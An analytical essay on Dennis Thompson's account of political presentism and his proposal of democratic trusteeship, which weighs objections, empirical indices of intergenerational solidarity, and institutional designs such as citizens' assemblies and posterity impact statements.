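# Dennis Thompson on Political Presentism and Democratic Trusteeship for Future Generations

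## Why democracies favour the present

Political presentism is a bias in a democracy's laws in favour of present over future generations. Dennis F. Thompson gave the term this meaning in *Representing Future Generations* (2010) and proposed a remedy, democratic trusteeship, under which people alive now look after the democratic process for later citizens. Thompson (1940–2025) was an American theorist of representation and political ethics who taught at Princeton and then at Harvard, where he founded the ethics centre. With Amy Gutmann he wrote *Democracy and Disagreement* and other books arguing that democracy depends on reasoned exchange and mutual respect as well as on aggregation, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Dennis Frank Thompson, 84* (2026).

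Most democrats accept that people bound by a law should have a voice in making it. When some group lacks a voice, the usual cure is to widen the vote or improve representation. Neither helps people who do not exist yet. They can later try to change the laws they inherit, but by then a resource may be gone or an institution corrupted. Thompson's examples include long-term environmental risks, the consequences of genetic engineering, population growth and neglect of the democratic process itself. He thinks the problem has become more urgent because laws now reach further into the future and governments know more about their effects.

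Thompson thinks the bias has some benefits. Elected governments answer to living people, so they are less likely than other regimes to sacrifice a whole generation to some distant goal, and less open to the utopians and zealots who call for such sacrifices. The political scientist Michael MacKenzie (2017), in *Ourselves in Time*, gives Mao's Great Leap Forward as an example of what can happen without that protection. He adds that undervaluing the living is just as wrong as undervaluing the unborn, if a person's position in time does not affect their moral worth.

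### Four sources of the bias

Thompson begins with people's tendency to prefer the immediate to the distant, in what they fear as well as in what they want. A government that responds to them carries this preference into law. The preference differs from selfishness, since someone who cares about nobody else can still neglect their own future interests. As evidence, he cites a survey from the early 1990s in which respondents attached less importance to saving lives in the future than to saving lives today. He also notes that later studies traced at least some of this heavy discounting to the way the surveys framed their questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

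Another source of this bias is a respectable argument for democracy, that the people affected by a law judge it best. John Stuart Mill held that each person is the only safe guardian of their own rights and interests, and a version of the idea goes back to Aristotle (the wearer knows where the shoe pinches). If the argument is right, representatives should give great weight to what constituents report about a law's effects on them. People who will be alive in 2150 can't report how today's laws will affect them, so laws can favour the present even if citizens aren't selfish. Theories that treat democracy as adding up group preferences tie the result even more closely to people who already have preferences.

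Democratic rulers also favour the present because they hold power for a limited time, after which they face re-election or retire. Well-intentioned ministers will want to make a difference while still in office, and Thompson suspects that good intentions may even strengthen the pull towards quick results. The press, which also focuses on the immediate, reinforces this pull.

The last reason is the political weight of older voters, who are numerous and whom, Thompson argues, law and policy favour. Whether a pension favours the present depends, in his view, on whose time horizon one takes. Social Security, the US public pension system, pays today's retired people largely out of today's taxes. It provides for an individual's future, but it also lets the majority governing at any given moment give money to people who are old now and place the obligation on younger workers and on children who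 cannot yet vote. That could still be fair if each generation collected in its turn what it had paid for the one before. Thompson denies that younger people can expect a proportionate return, but he gives no figures, and his example depends on this claim. An article published by the Carnegie Council, on an index of intergenerational justice, also concludes that a country's age distribution is not necessarily the best predictor of how it treats its young, and that policy matters more.

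Thompson treats presentism as a failure of morality, because the people who make the sacrifice are different from those who benefit. He distinguishes it from the more familiar failure of prudence, in which people neglect their own later interests, as when a town lets its only bridge decay and the same residents are inconvenienced ten years later. People can be argued out of imprudence by being shown that they will benefit themselves. Young voters, for example, may support pensions because they expect to grow old. This appeal to self-interest doesn't work on behalf of people a century away.

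Many policies involve both failures. Suppose a carbon tax brings some benefits within thirty years and others over three centuries. An appeal to self-interest can persuade a twenty-five-year-old voter to pay for the benefits of the first thirty years, and perhaps a little more for the sake of their children, but it gives them no reason to pay for the rest.

### The excuses Thompson rejects

Many theorists assume that ordinary democratic theory can handle the claims of future citizens. Some point out that generations overlap and the citizen body changes gradually, that people care about their children and grandchildren, and that politicians care about sustaining the institutions they serve in. Thompson accepts these connections but says they weaken for more distant generations, while many policies have their largest effects a century or more ahead.

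Others argue that later generations will be richer, will inherit our knowledge and technology, and so should be able to look after themselves. Thompson replies that some harms are irreversible, most obviously damage to the atmosphere, and that people who suffer them need not regard inherited technology as reasonable compensation. He extends the point to politics. Democracies depend on informal norms that take a long time to develop, and on citizens' willingness to keep believing in democracy even when their own governments fall short. Once that confidence starts to erode, it may be impossible to restore. This is the stronger half of the reply, because a forecast of economic growth does not show whether political institutions will be in working order.

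A more attractive excuse appeals to justice: today's poor should come first, and it would be unfair to take resources from them for the sake of the disadvantaged of the future. Thompson answers that this argument separates foreigners from future citizens too sharply. In the distant future, the citizens of any one state are as likely to descend from people now living in another country as from its own present citizens, if the states survive at all. He allows that rich countries may owe more aid to poor ones before they worry about the debts their own next few generations will carry, but he denies that this justifies heavily discounting more distant generations everywhere. His reply is more effective against someone who pictures "the future" as our own well-off great-grandchildren than against someone who compares the poorest people now with the poorest people later, wherever they live. The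 second person still needs to know how to divide a budget, and Thompson offers no rule for doing so.

The excuse Thompson takes most seriously is uncertainty. We cannot trace all the harms that present states cause to future ones, or be confident that our remedies will work. We do not know whether future people will want national parks, or even need renewable fuels. According to this argument, given such ignorance, any plausible discount rate (the yearly percentage by which an analyst shrinks a future benefit) leaves distant generations with no weight. At 3 per cent a year, for example, a benefit two hundred years away counts for about one 370th of the same benefit today.

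Thompson concedes that the objection that we cannot know what future people will want has considerable force against any theory that tries to list their wants and instructs representatives to supply them. He finds the radical form of this objection implausible because some guesses are safe. Nobody is likely to want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. Whatever else future people want, they will need some way of deciding together which harms to tolerate and which goods to pursue. The less we know about their wishes, the stronger the case for protecting their ability to choose rather than choosing for them. Thompson therefore uses an argument for ignoring future citizens to support his view that present citizens should protect the democratic process.

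### Do democracies do worse?

The view that democracies favour the present is common. MacKenzie (2013), in *Future Publics*, lists the usual grounds for it: short electoral cycles, voters' immediate concerns, powerful actors with short-term interests, and the political powerlessness of people who do not yet exist. Thompson's account of the sources of presentism largely overlaps with this list, though he does not treat powerful short-term interests as a separate source.

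MacKenzie himself thinks the pessimists overlook what democratic practice can do. In *Ourselves in Time*, he bases his argument on humility, which he understands as an accurate view of one's own importance relative to others. In a good deliberative setting, people have to listen to opponents, make concessions and put their claims in terms that others might accept. Once someone makes an issue's time dimension explicit (in a debate over a budget deficit or a pension plan, say), participants meet different views of the future as well as different interests. Speakers then gain by presenting their proposals as good for later generations, and their rivals have a motive to expose false claims. He writes in *Future publics* that short-term positions can become political liabilities under the right conditions.

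MacKenzie's argument is mostly about what could happen, and it applies only in certain circumstances. It also conflicts with Thompson's less than it seems to. If better deliberation can reduce the bias, then the bias is a tendency of existing democracies that people can design against, and Thompson's argument also depends on this.

The comparative evidence looks more threatening to the claim that democracies favour the present. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) examine what longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, implies for institutions. They grant that elections focus politicians on the next vote, but report that the only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong positive correlation between democracy and "intergenerational solidarity".

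That measure is the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which the scientist Jamie McQuilkin created and then revised for a 2020 book by the writer Roman Krznaric. As Roman Krznaric's *About the Index* explains, it aims to capture investments or sacrifices intended to increase or sustain the wellbeing of future generations. It has three dimensions with three indicators each:

- environmental: change in forest cover, carbon footprint relative to GDP, and the share of renewable and nuclear energy
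- economic: wealth inequality, the current account balance, and national savings adjusted for the depletion of other kinds of capital
- social: pupils per teacher in primary schools, child mortality compared with what national income would predict, and the birth rate

A tenth indicator penalises fossil fuel production. If $E$, $K$ and $S$ are a country's average scores on the environmental, economic and social dimensions, and $F$ is its fossil fuel score (100 for no production), the total is

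$$(E \times K \times S)^{1/3} \times (F/100)^{0.1}$$

The geometric mean limits how far one kind of capital can make up for another. A country scoring 90, 90 and 10 gets about 43 before the penalty, compared with 63 under a simple average.

The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Intergenerational Solidarity Index* (2022) covers 122 countries and finds that all but four of the top 25 are democracies and all but four of the bottom 25 are autocracies. China, an autocracy with a high score, is a notable exception. Roman Krznaric's *Intergenerational Solidarity Index* plots the scores against a standard measure of liberal democracy and against state fragility. It warns that wealth may influence both variables in the fragility plot. The same worry applies to the democracy plot, because rich countries are more often democracies and can afford more teachers.

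For testing Thompson, though, the index's omissions matter more. McQuilkin considered measuring state spending on the old versus the young but rejected it, partly for lack of data, and also rejected pension spending and the discount rates that governments apply to public projects. The near-term presentism that Thompson describes would show up in these measures. No indicator covers the health of democratic institutions. The index also looks at solidarity only within nations, so a country can score well on savings it has built up at other countries' expense, as Roman Krznaric's account acknowledges.

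Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) cover a much longer period in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, which studies more than 100 countries decade by decade from 1960 to 2019. They built a proxy for what they call long-term benevolence from six indicators. Three concern whether political elites give reasons for big decisions, justify them by appeal to the common good, and respect counterarguments. The other three are the share of spending that goes to public goods, equality of access to basic education, and equality of access to basic healthcare. The score is the indicators' main common component, which accounts for about two-thirds of their variation.

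Democracies scored higher on average than autocracies in every decade, by more than 0.85 of a standard deviation after controlling for geography, religion, legal origin and population density. A larger share of democracies than of autocracies exceeded any given score. In the 2010s, Singapore was the only autocracy among the top twenty countries, and Paraguay was the only democracy among the bottom twenty.

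Millemaci and colleagues are cautious about causation, since countries that were going to govern well anyway may also have been more likely to become democracies. They also recognise that their indicators for giving reasons and respecting counterarguments come close to measuring parts of democracy itself. When they dropped those indicators, most of the results held, but the narrower score no longer predicted later public investment, which they had used as one check on the measure's validity. They left out environmental sustainability because the data do not go back far enough. Their measure is also of limited use for the present question because it deliberately combines a long time horizon with care for citizens' welfare, and good schools and clinics benefit people who are already alive. A government could score very well on it even if its carbon emissions harmed people in the twenty-third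 century.

I don't think a higher score for democracies could by itself refute Thompson. He compares how a democracy treats future citizens with what it owes them, and he never claims that autocracies treat them better.

By contrast, Thompson opens by conceding that democracies protect people from rulers who would sacrifice lives for a distant goal. Both measures rank countries against one another without setting a level that would count as enough, so even the best-scoring country could be giving its future citizens too little.

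The findings count against concluding from his diagnosis that rulers free of elections would take better care of the future. Autocrats don't have to plan around elections, but on this evidence few have used that freedom for their citizens' long-term good. Schmidt and Barrett make a similar point about the environment, noting that even writers sympathetic to authoritarian responses to climate change often acknowledge that authoritarian governments have a poor record.

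A direct test of Thompson's four sources of presentism would compare democracies with each other. If limited terms cause presentism, governments with longer terms should legislate differently for the distant future. If older voters cause it, spending patterns should shift as electorates age. Neither index was designed to detect such differences, and Thompson offers mechanisms and examples but not the measurements needed. His account of why the bias should exist is persuasive, but it remains unclear how large the bias is and which of the four sources contributes most.

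## What trustees should protect

Thompson argues that trustees should protect future people's power to decide for themselves, rather than promote their welfare or secure them a fair share of resources. He thinks that justice and welfare matter, but that the leading theories of both face problems when applied to people who do not exist yet, and that neither kind of theory settles who should have a say.

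### The trouble with justice and welfare

Many theories of justice derive their principles from an agreement, usually imaginary, among the people who will live under those principles. Future citizens can't easily be parties to it, because the principles the parties choose will influence how many children people have and when, and therefore who the future citizens are. Thompson thinks it makes no sense to include people who will not exist if the others make the agreement.

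In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles self-interested people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society or their generation. He hoped to show that they would accept a duty to save for later generations. Thompson, following the philosopher Brian Barry, explains why they would not. Their decision cannot change whether earlier generations saved, so a rule that requires saving can only make them worse off, unless they care about their successors, and people's concern for their descendants fades quickly over the generations. Rawls later required the parties to choose a savings principle they would want all previous generations to have followed. This produces the duty, but only by adding the kind of moral consideration that Rawls had designed the original choice to avoid. In Thompson's view, people who reason this way are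 beginning to think like trustees.

Thompson's criticism weakens one argument for the duty more than the duty itself. According to Zwarthoed's summary of Rawls in *Political Representation of Future Generations* (2018), each generation must save until its society can secure just institutions and basic liberties, after which saving is optional. These savings include natural resources, knowledge and well-functioning political institutions, so Rawls's principle already covers much of what Thompson wants to protect.

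The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, is harder to avoid. Suppose a government must choose between using up its cheap fuel and conserving it. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after a century or two each policy will have produced a different population. A woman living in the depleted world of 2200 cannot say that conservation would have been better for her, because she would never have existed under it. As long as her life is worth living, depletion has not made her worse off.

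Zwarthoed applies the puzzle to a representative of future people who has to vote for either depletion or conservation. Each policy would bring different people into existence, and the representative speaks for those who would exist under the policy she votes for. This means that no vote could let her constituents down, which is absurd.

Most philosophers probably believe the problem has a solution, according to the Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025). One suggestion is to give rights to future persons as a type, whoever they turn out to be, instead of to particular individuals. Thompson himself concludes that opponents of depletion must appeal to something like the value of human flourishing in the future. He doubts that ordinary political representation, which links a representative to identifiable constituents, can accommodate such an abstract value.

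Utilitarians seem better placed to deal with the non-identity problem, since they compare states of the world and do not need to show that anyone in particular is worse off. Thompson thinks this makes their theory less motivating, because it gives up the reason most citizens find persuasive for respecting future generations, which is that we might otherwise make individuals worse off. He notes that some utilitarians have suggested not publicising the problem widely, in case citizens respond by doing less for the future than the utilitarian calculation requires.

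He also objects to the form of utilitarianism that maximises total welfare. Ten billion people with a welfare of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, while a hundred billion people with a welfare of 9 each have a total of 900 billion. On this view the second population is better, although its members are much worse off, and present citizens should encourage population growth as long as the total keeps rising. The objection does not apply to utilitarians who maximise average welfare. The point about motivation applies more widely, and may also apply to Thompson, who offers no evidence that voters would more readily make sacrifices for the democratic capacities of strangers in 2200 than for those strangers' health.

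Thompson's best argument would hold even without these difficulties. Democrats give living citizens a voice whether or not those citizens hold the correct theory of justice, because some disputes don't depend on justice or utility, because people reasonably disagree about both, and because self-government should sometimes prevail even when it is clear what justice demands. Anyone who accepts these reasons for living citizens needs a special argument for ignoring them when the citizens live later, and even a perfect theory of just savings would not provide one.

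### The principle and its two versions

Thompson's principle of democratic trusteeship is that present generations should protect the democratic process so that later citizens keep competent control over their collective decisions. A majority has competent control when it can express a judgment that is sufficiently settled and adequately informed. Thompson adds that this capacity depends on social and political institutions strong enough to support at least a minimal form of democratic government.

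He offers two versions. The less demanding one requires the present generation to leave its successors at least as much capacity for collective decision-making as it has itself. He models it on John Locke's condition for taking land out of common ownership, that the taker leave "enough, and as good" for others. The more demanding version requires each generation to maximise its successors' control, up to the point where its own control begins to fall. If $C_0$ stands for the capacity of present citizens and $C_t$ for that of citizens at some later time, the first version requires

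$$C_t \geq C_0,$$

while the second requires making $C_t$ as large as possible without reducing $C_0$. (Thompson uses no symbols and proposes no unit for measuring capacity.)

If a country's legislators have drawn the electoral districts to keep themselves in office, the first version requires citizens only to hand on the same districts and do no further damage, while the second requires them to redraw the districts. The first version also allows a slow decline. If a war or a financial crisis weakens one generation's institutions, that generation owes the next only the reduced level, which becomes the new baseline. The second version avoids this but could be very expensive, because it requires a generation to keep doing more until it would lose some of its own control, and a generation can spend a great deal on civic education or public archives without losing any. Thompson acknowledges that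 the second version's demands may be excessive and unrealistic. He declines to choose between the versions because both direct present representatives to protect future democratic capacity, but trustees would have to choose when deciding whether to challenge an inherited defect.

### Which constraints on later majorities are allowed

Thompson's principle permits constraints on later majorities, but only those necessary to make a majority competent. He rejects the simpler approach of maximising popular control and leaving later majorities free to do whatever they like, because an earlier majority could then place no constraints on them, even ones they would be glad to have. He also thinks popular control is valuable only when it expresses a genuine will rather than a passing impulse or an uninformed preference.

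Protection for a free press or regular elections would plausibly pass this test, but a constitutional ceiling on income tax would not, even if today's voters favored it. Present majorities should also leave open, as far as possible, changes to the form of democracy itself, including a new electoral system that would change what counts as a majority.

An entrenched law is harder to change than it was to adopt. In the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (2016), the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy argues that rigid constitutions can impose the founders' will on later generations, but can also make it more likely that those generations enjoy democratic rules and basic rights. Thompson's test would not obviously allow some of his examples. In one, from 1997, Chile's Supreme Court relied on a constitutional right to live in an environment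 free from contamination to stop a company logging 270,000 hectares of forest in Tierra del Fuego, and interpreted the right as protecting future generations too. The ruling protected a forest that later Chileans may well want, but it is much less clear that it made them better able to reach an informed collective judgment.

Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, gives another reason for allowing some constraints. A generation that refuses to bind its successors at all, for the sake of their self-determination, still imposes the value of self-determination on them, and it leaves the next generation free to bind the one after that. Someone who wants every later generation to govern itself therefore has to protect the institutions that let it do so.

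### What the narrower mandate gains

A traditional trustee uses their own judgment about what is good for their constituents, unlike a delegate, who follows instructions. A traditional trustee for people in the twenty-third century would have to judge what energy supply, health care and parks would be good for them. Thompson's trustees protect the democratic process and leave those choices to the people who will live with them.

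This mandate does not refer to particular individuals, so a trustee can compare the state of the democratic process under two policies without asking whether anyone is better or worse off. A trustee also does not need to know much about future preferences. The principle does not prescribe a single form of democracy, since later citizens may want proportional representation, more referendums or a parliamentary system instead of a presidential one.

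The first of these advantages isn't unique to trusteeship. A rule that every generation should have enough clean water, whoever belongs to it, doesn't depend on identifying particular individuals either. The case for the narrow mandate therefore has to rest on what we don't know about future people and on their claim to settle their own disagreements.

Thompson's *Democratic Trusteeship* (2016) shifts the emphasis from the general principle to the institution. In *Institutions for Future Generations*, the editors, González-Ricoy and Gosseries (2016), grouped the chapter with institutional proposals, apart from the theoretical chapters on justice and representation. Rutsche's (2017) review of the book, also titled *Institutions for Future Generations*, quotes the chapter's main proposal, an independent body whose members act as trustees "charged with the responsibility of the political system".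 Thompson had already described such a body in 2010, but there he began from a duty of the whole present generation and called his examples of the body's powers speculative. The purpose of trusteeship is the same in 2016, and he repeats his image of bifocals, through which people can see both their own democratic interests and those of future citizens, although in 2010 he wrote "needs" instead of "interests".

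### Can the present rule the future?

The political theorist Ludvig Beckman denies that we rule future people. In a 2013 passage that *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* (Gosseries, 2021) quotes, he argues that a law applies only as long as the government in power affirms it. Future people are free to change our laws, and if they don't, this is presumably because they want to keep them. So if democracy requires a voice only for the people a government rules, it doesn't require us to give future people a voice in our decisions.

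Gosseries tests the claim by comparing time with territory. A state can apply its criminal law to acts committed abroad because the offender may return or may own property in the state's territory that it can seize. He then imagines an Armenian law of 2021 that orders a special commemoration in 2115. If the Armenians of 2114 repeal it, the legislators of 2021 can do nothing, because nobody can travel back to face punishment and no official of 2021 can travel forward to enforce the law. He concludes that leaving rules to people whose lives do not overlap with ours does not amount to ruling them. He adds that duties of justice to them still hold, much as a country can owe its neighbours protection from a power plant without owing them a vote on building it.

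But generations overlap, and Rose uses this against Beckman. People born just after a law passes live under it for decades as a minority among the people who made it. If the median age stays at about forty, those born since the law passed take about forty years to become half the population, and longer to become half the electorate. Rose also points out that rulers inherit most of their politics and have limited room to change it. Entrenched laws weaken Beckman's presumption further. If 60 per cent of future citizens want to repeal a clause but the constitution requires two-thirds, the clause stays in force.

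Thompson's answer is again irreversibility: a parliament in 2150 can repeal a drilling licence from 2030 but can't put the oil back. This is correct, but it doesn't refute Beckman, who can reply that harming people is different from governing them. Beckman makes this reply in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* (2025), responding to a later work in which Gosseries holds that today's decisions do govern future people. Beckman argues that imposing burdens is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing. He holds that governing depends on de facto authority (roughly, that people actually treat someone's directives as binding), which he thinks people today are unlikely ever to have over future people.

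Beckman's objection applies most strongly to theories that count future people among the citizens entitled to a share in today's decisions. Lawrence and Reder (2025) defend such a theory in *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*. They argue from the principle that people affected by a decision should have a role in making it to the conclusion that proxies should represent future generations. Another problem for these theories is that future people may vastly outnumber the living. As Zwarthoed notes, an equal vote for each of them could therefore give the future excessive priority over the present.

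Beckman's objection partly applies to Thompson, who motivates his proposal by saying that future citizens will be bound by laws they had no voice in making. But Thompson's principle does not need that premise. Beckman is confident that future people can change our laws, which assumes that they will have free elections, a working legislature and enough information to know what they are repealing. Thompson wants trustees to protect these conditions. If a present government dismantles them, future people lose the freedom that Beckman's objection relies on.

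### Representation without consent

Political representatives normally get their authority from people who choose them, tell them their wishes and can remove them. Future people can do none of this. In a blog article, Edinburgh University Press (2024) calls their voicelessness "insuperable" because we can guess that they will need basic goods, but we cannot learn what they think of our decisions. The article concludes that consent and participation, two of the main sources of democratic legitimacy, are missing.

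Some theorists reply that representation does not always need authorisation. The Blog of the APA describes three alternatives. Someone may count as a representative because a relevant audience, such as a court, recognises them as one. They may share interests with the people represented, as today's young perhaps do with the unborn. Or they may be independent and expert enough to act as those people would have acted. Beckman now doubts that authorisation is always necessary. But he argues in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (2023) that even if proxies can speak for the unborn, the unborn still can't create or amend the constitution they will live under, so full democratic legitimacy across generations is impossible.

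Zwarthoed compares trustees to judges and nannies, whom we choose carefully for their competence and motives because close supervision is impractical. The comparison is limited because parents can dismiss a nanny when their child comes home with bruises, but people living in 2150 cannot tell us that a trustee was serving some cause of their own. According to the Blog of the APA, the political theorist Anja Karnein fears that representatives may find it convenient to speak for people who cannot contradict them.

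Thompson concedes that future citizens cannot be constituents in any normal sense. The narrow mandate he gives trustees reduces the problem, since a trustee can oppose the cancellation of elections without predicting what people in 2150 will think about taxes. Trustees would still have a duty to protect the democratic process even if we stopped calling it representation. An unelected body's authority to obstruct a living majority in the name of that duty is still open to challenge, and it depends on how people choose the body's members and how much power they give it.

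### Is a working democracy enough?

In 2150, a country could have excellent elections, honest courts and well-informed voters, and still have only two options, building sea walls or abandoning its coast. By Thompson's definition, its citizens might have competent control because they can reach a settled and informed judgment, but they would still have good reason to complain about their ancestors.

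Many writers on future generations therefore want a wider mandate. Zwarthoed would include welfare provision, education, technology and minority languages along with democratic institutions. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) treats Thompson's duty as part of a larger duty to pass on social and natural goods at least as robust as our own. The standard in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term* is whether governments meet their responsibilities to create just and ecologically sustainable societies.

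One reply is that environmental damage counts when it threatens the democratic process. A state that cannot feed its people is unlikely to keep holding fair elections, and Thompson includes robust social institutions among the conditions of competent control. The German Constitutional Court suggested a broader link in a 2021 order that Gosseries quotes. It held that the emissions allowed until 2030 would narrow the options left afterwards so much that they endangered practically every freedom protected by fundamental rights. A trustee could adopt this reasoning and treat a lost option as a lost capacity to decide. But almost any large policy closes off some options, so trustees would soon be judging energy, pensions and land use, and would need the predictions that Thompson hoped to spare them.

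Good institutions are also useful for many purposes. Schmidt and Barrett argue that they help a society deal with pandemics, international crises and climate change, and that a country's early institutions limit which ones it can have later. They cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe cycles in which inclusive politics and inclusive economies reinforce each other, and opposite cycles in which a narrow elite captures both. If that is right, protecting the process now will also improve later people's welfare somewhat, though it won't restore a lost ice sheet.

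This objection applies to Thompson's principle, at least if trusteeship is supposed to cover everything we owe the future. He can reply that it is not, since he says that principles of justice and utility need supplementing, which leaves room for other duties and for other institutions to carry them out. He still has to explain why his trustees should ignore those other duties. Ignorance of what future citizens will want cannot be the whole explanation, because he grants that some guesses about it are safe. A better reason, though not one he gives, is that an unelected body has a stronger claim to guard the rules of democratic competition than to set a country's energy policy. But then, of the examples Thompson uses to introduce presentism, only neglect of the democratic process falls squarely within the trustees' mandate. It is also unclear whether the principle covers human extinction,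 because it assumes that there will be a democratic state for future citizens to belong to.

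## Choosing the trustees and their powers

Thompson thinks a body that protects the democratic process for future citizens may have too little power to help them, or may use its power for its own ends. He considers weakness the more likely failure in present democracies. Since future citizens cannot hold trustees to account, Thompson relies on the demands of the role to guide trustees' conduct. A public defender argues hard for clients she may dislike because that is her job and her colleagues expect it. He thinks a well-designed office could similarly lead trustees to serve future citizens.

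### Reserved seats in the legislature

The legislature is the natural place for such a role, because its members make the laws and answer to voters. Thompson examines two plans for reserving seats in it. In 1996 Andrew Dobson proposed that a "proxy electorate", made up of members of groups committed to environmental sustainability, should choose special representatives for the future. Members of these groups would have two votes each and everyone else would have one. Kristian Skagen Ekeli objected that such groups do not cover all the important interests of future people, and in 2005 he proposed giving every citizen two votes, one for an ordinary representative and one for an "F-representative". Any group legitimately devoted to future generations could nominate candidates for the reserved seats, and the winners could delay legislation. The government would strictly regulate which groups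 qualified, to stop parties from running in both contests.

Thompson thinks both plans violate the principle of equality used to justify them. Seats can't be allotted in proportion to the number of future people, so the plans set an arbitrary quota, typically two, which is also too small to have much influence. He accepts that existing systems depart from strict equality, for instance when officials draw districts to help racial minorities, but says those departures serve democratic principles and don't fix a number of seats regardless of how the electorate changes. Dobson's plan also gives some citizens more votes than others. Ekeli's plan avoids this but weakens free association, since a government that disliked a new party could rule that it was not really devoted to the future.

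Both plans also leave the choice to living voters. The political theorist Jörg Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, argues that in any election for guardians of the future, candidates who promised short-term benefits would have an advantage. This is a serious problem for Ekeli, because the same voters would fill both the ordinary and the reserved seats.

### Tribunes, experts or ordinary citizens

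Thompson prefers a body outside the legislature, modeled on the tribunes of the plebs, who defended the common people in the Roman Republic. At the height of their power, the tribunes could veto legislation, intervene in court cases and force the legislature to consider their own proposals. They usually served a single fixed term and were not accountable to anyone during it. Thompson wants to keep their independence, their special duty to the unrepresented and their control over the legislative agenda, but not their power to execute people who obstructed them. He acknowledges that the comparison fails at one important point, because the plebs, unlike future generations, existed and elected their tribunes.

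Thompson sees two modern equivalents, a commission and a citizens' assembly. A commission can recruit experts, but its members would be unaccountable and unlike the ordinary citizens they represent. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen largely by lottery, so they would be more like those citizens.

Thompson's main example is the assembly that British Columbia set up in 2004 to decide whether the province should change its electoral system. His manuscript gives its size as "some 60", but it had 160 members and a chair. Organisers drew one man and one woman by lot from each of the province's 79 electoral districts and added two Aboriginal members. The assembly studied electoral systems, held public hearings and deliberated. It recommended the single transferable vote, under which voters rank the candidates in districts that each elect several members. In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7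 per cent of voters supported the change, including majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. The government required 60 per cent, so the old system stayed. In a second referendum in 2009, about 39 per cent supported the proposal.

According to Thompson, nearly all the assembly's members became remarkably competent and rose above parochial concerns. That is good evidence that ordinary people can handle the kind of question trustees would face. But the assembly had less than a year to answer one question, and then dissolved. A permanent body would have to deal with governments that had learned how to lobby it.

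Byskov and Hyams, in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, propose that a legitimate representative is someone whom future people could reasonably be expected to accept. They compare this with a relative who consents to treatment for an unconscious patient and must ask what the patient would have wanted. For climate planning, they favour communities that climate change already harms, because these communities know what such a life is like and shared experience tends to produce empathy. They confine their argument to climate, but applied to Thompson's narrower task, it would support choosing people who have lived under a government that cancelled elections or kept them off the electoral roll. A lottery in a stable democracy would select few such people.

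### The seven powers

Thompson's speculative list contains seven powers.

A suspensive intervention would let the trustees temporarily stop an action by the legislature or executive if they could show that it would seriously impair the democratic process in the future. Thompson suggests they might challenge only political procedures, for example by claiming a legislature had unduly limited the discretion of later majorities. They could not overrule anyone, and an independent court would have to review their challenge. He thinks the power to challenge matters more than a power to overrule, because it would create a prominent public forum for debating the effects on future citizens.

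A posterity impact statement is a published justification for any adverse effect that a government's actions might have on future citizens' democratic capacities. Thompson models it on the environmental impact assessments that the United States and the European Union require. The government would have to meet two tests:

- the measure is necessary to implement the will of current citizens
- no alternative that restricts future citizens less could achieve the same end at reasonable cost

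An independent authority, "perhaps the trustees themselves", would hear the government's defence. Thompson expects the main benefit to come earlier, when ministers draft a measure knowing they will have to defend it. If the trustees heard the defence, they would be judging statements they had demanded. Thompson mentions judicial review only for suspensions.

He sketches four of the other powers more briefly:

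- **Democratic balance sheets.** Governments at all levels would report each year on the democratic control their agencies had gained or lost, and the combined reports would show a "democratic deficit" or surplus. Thompson supplies no common unit, so it is unclear how anyone would set shorter polling hours against a better freedom-of-information law.
- **A contingency trust fund.** A government that damaged the democratic process would pay compensation into a fund, which the trustees would spend on repairs such as correcting defects in voting systems. Thompson expects the fund to be too small for major damage and values it largely as a symbol.
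- **Constitutional conventions.** The trustees could recommend a convention when entrenched rules no longer suited a country's circumstances. Delegates would have no strong partisan ties and could discuss only provisions that affect the democratic process.
- **International collaboration.** The trustees could make agreements with their counterparts abroad, if their own legislature approved.

The seventh power, seeking age-differentiated political rights, would include an upper age limit for voting or extra votes for parents.

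### A spending rule that needs 90 votes to repeal

Suppose a 100-seat legislature votes 51 to 49 to cap public spending at 35 per cent of national income and to require 90 votes to repeal the cap. Any 11 members ($100 - 90 + 1$) can then keep the cap in force. Parties that promised to repeal it could win 80 seats at the next election and still be unable to do so.

The government would have to admit in its impact statement that later majorities of 51 to 89 members would lose control over total spending. It would then have to show that the measure is necessary. An ordinary law would hold spending down for as long as the present majority lasted, so the 90-vote clause would matter only after that majority had gone. The government could reply that citizens want a lasting limit, perhaps because lenders charge less interest when a limit looks permanent. The first test is weak against this reply,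 because a government that describes the public's will broadly enough can make almost any restriction seem necessary.

The second test is harder to avoid. The legislature could have required 60 votes for repeal, required two separate repeal votes with an election in between, or let the cap lapse after ten years unless members renewed it. The government would have to explain why each of these would fail or have unacceptable drawbacks.

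If the explanation did not convince the trustees, they could suspend the rule and challenge its repeal clause in court, leaving the merits of low spending to the legislature. The court might uphold the whole rule, strike it down, or keep the cap but remove the clause, so that 51 members could repeal the cap. Thompson does not say what standard the judges should apply. If the constitution said nothing about entrenchment, the law that created the trustees would have to supply a standard. Otherwise, the judges might find the rule lawful and lift the suspension.

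A cap on total spending would probably fail Thompson's competence test, just as a constitutional ceiling on income tax would. The government's best argument is that heavy debt would leave later citizens with little to decide, since creditors would in effect set their budgets. That might justify requiring two votes with an election in between, to test whether a new majority's view was settled. It would not justify letting 51 members make a rule that 89 could not repeal.

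### Delaying laws or proposing them

Tremmel would let trustees introduce bills but not stop legislation, even temporarily. He argues that an unelected office is compatible with democratic legitimacy only if it cannot halt the legislature. Most parliaments could let the office introduce bills by changing their rules of procedure. Members would treat its bills like cross-party motions and could still reject them. Tremmel hopes this would answer the charge of "eco-dictatorship" and avoid creating another "veto player", an actor who must agree to any change.

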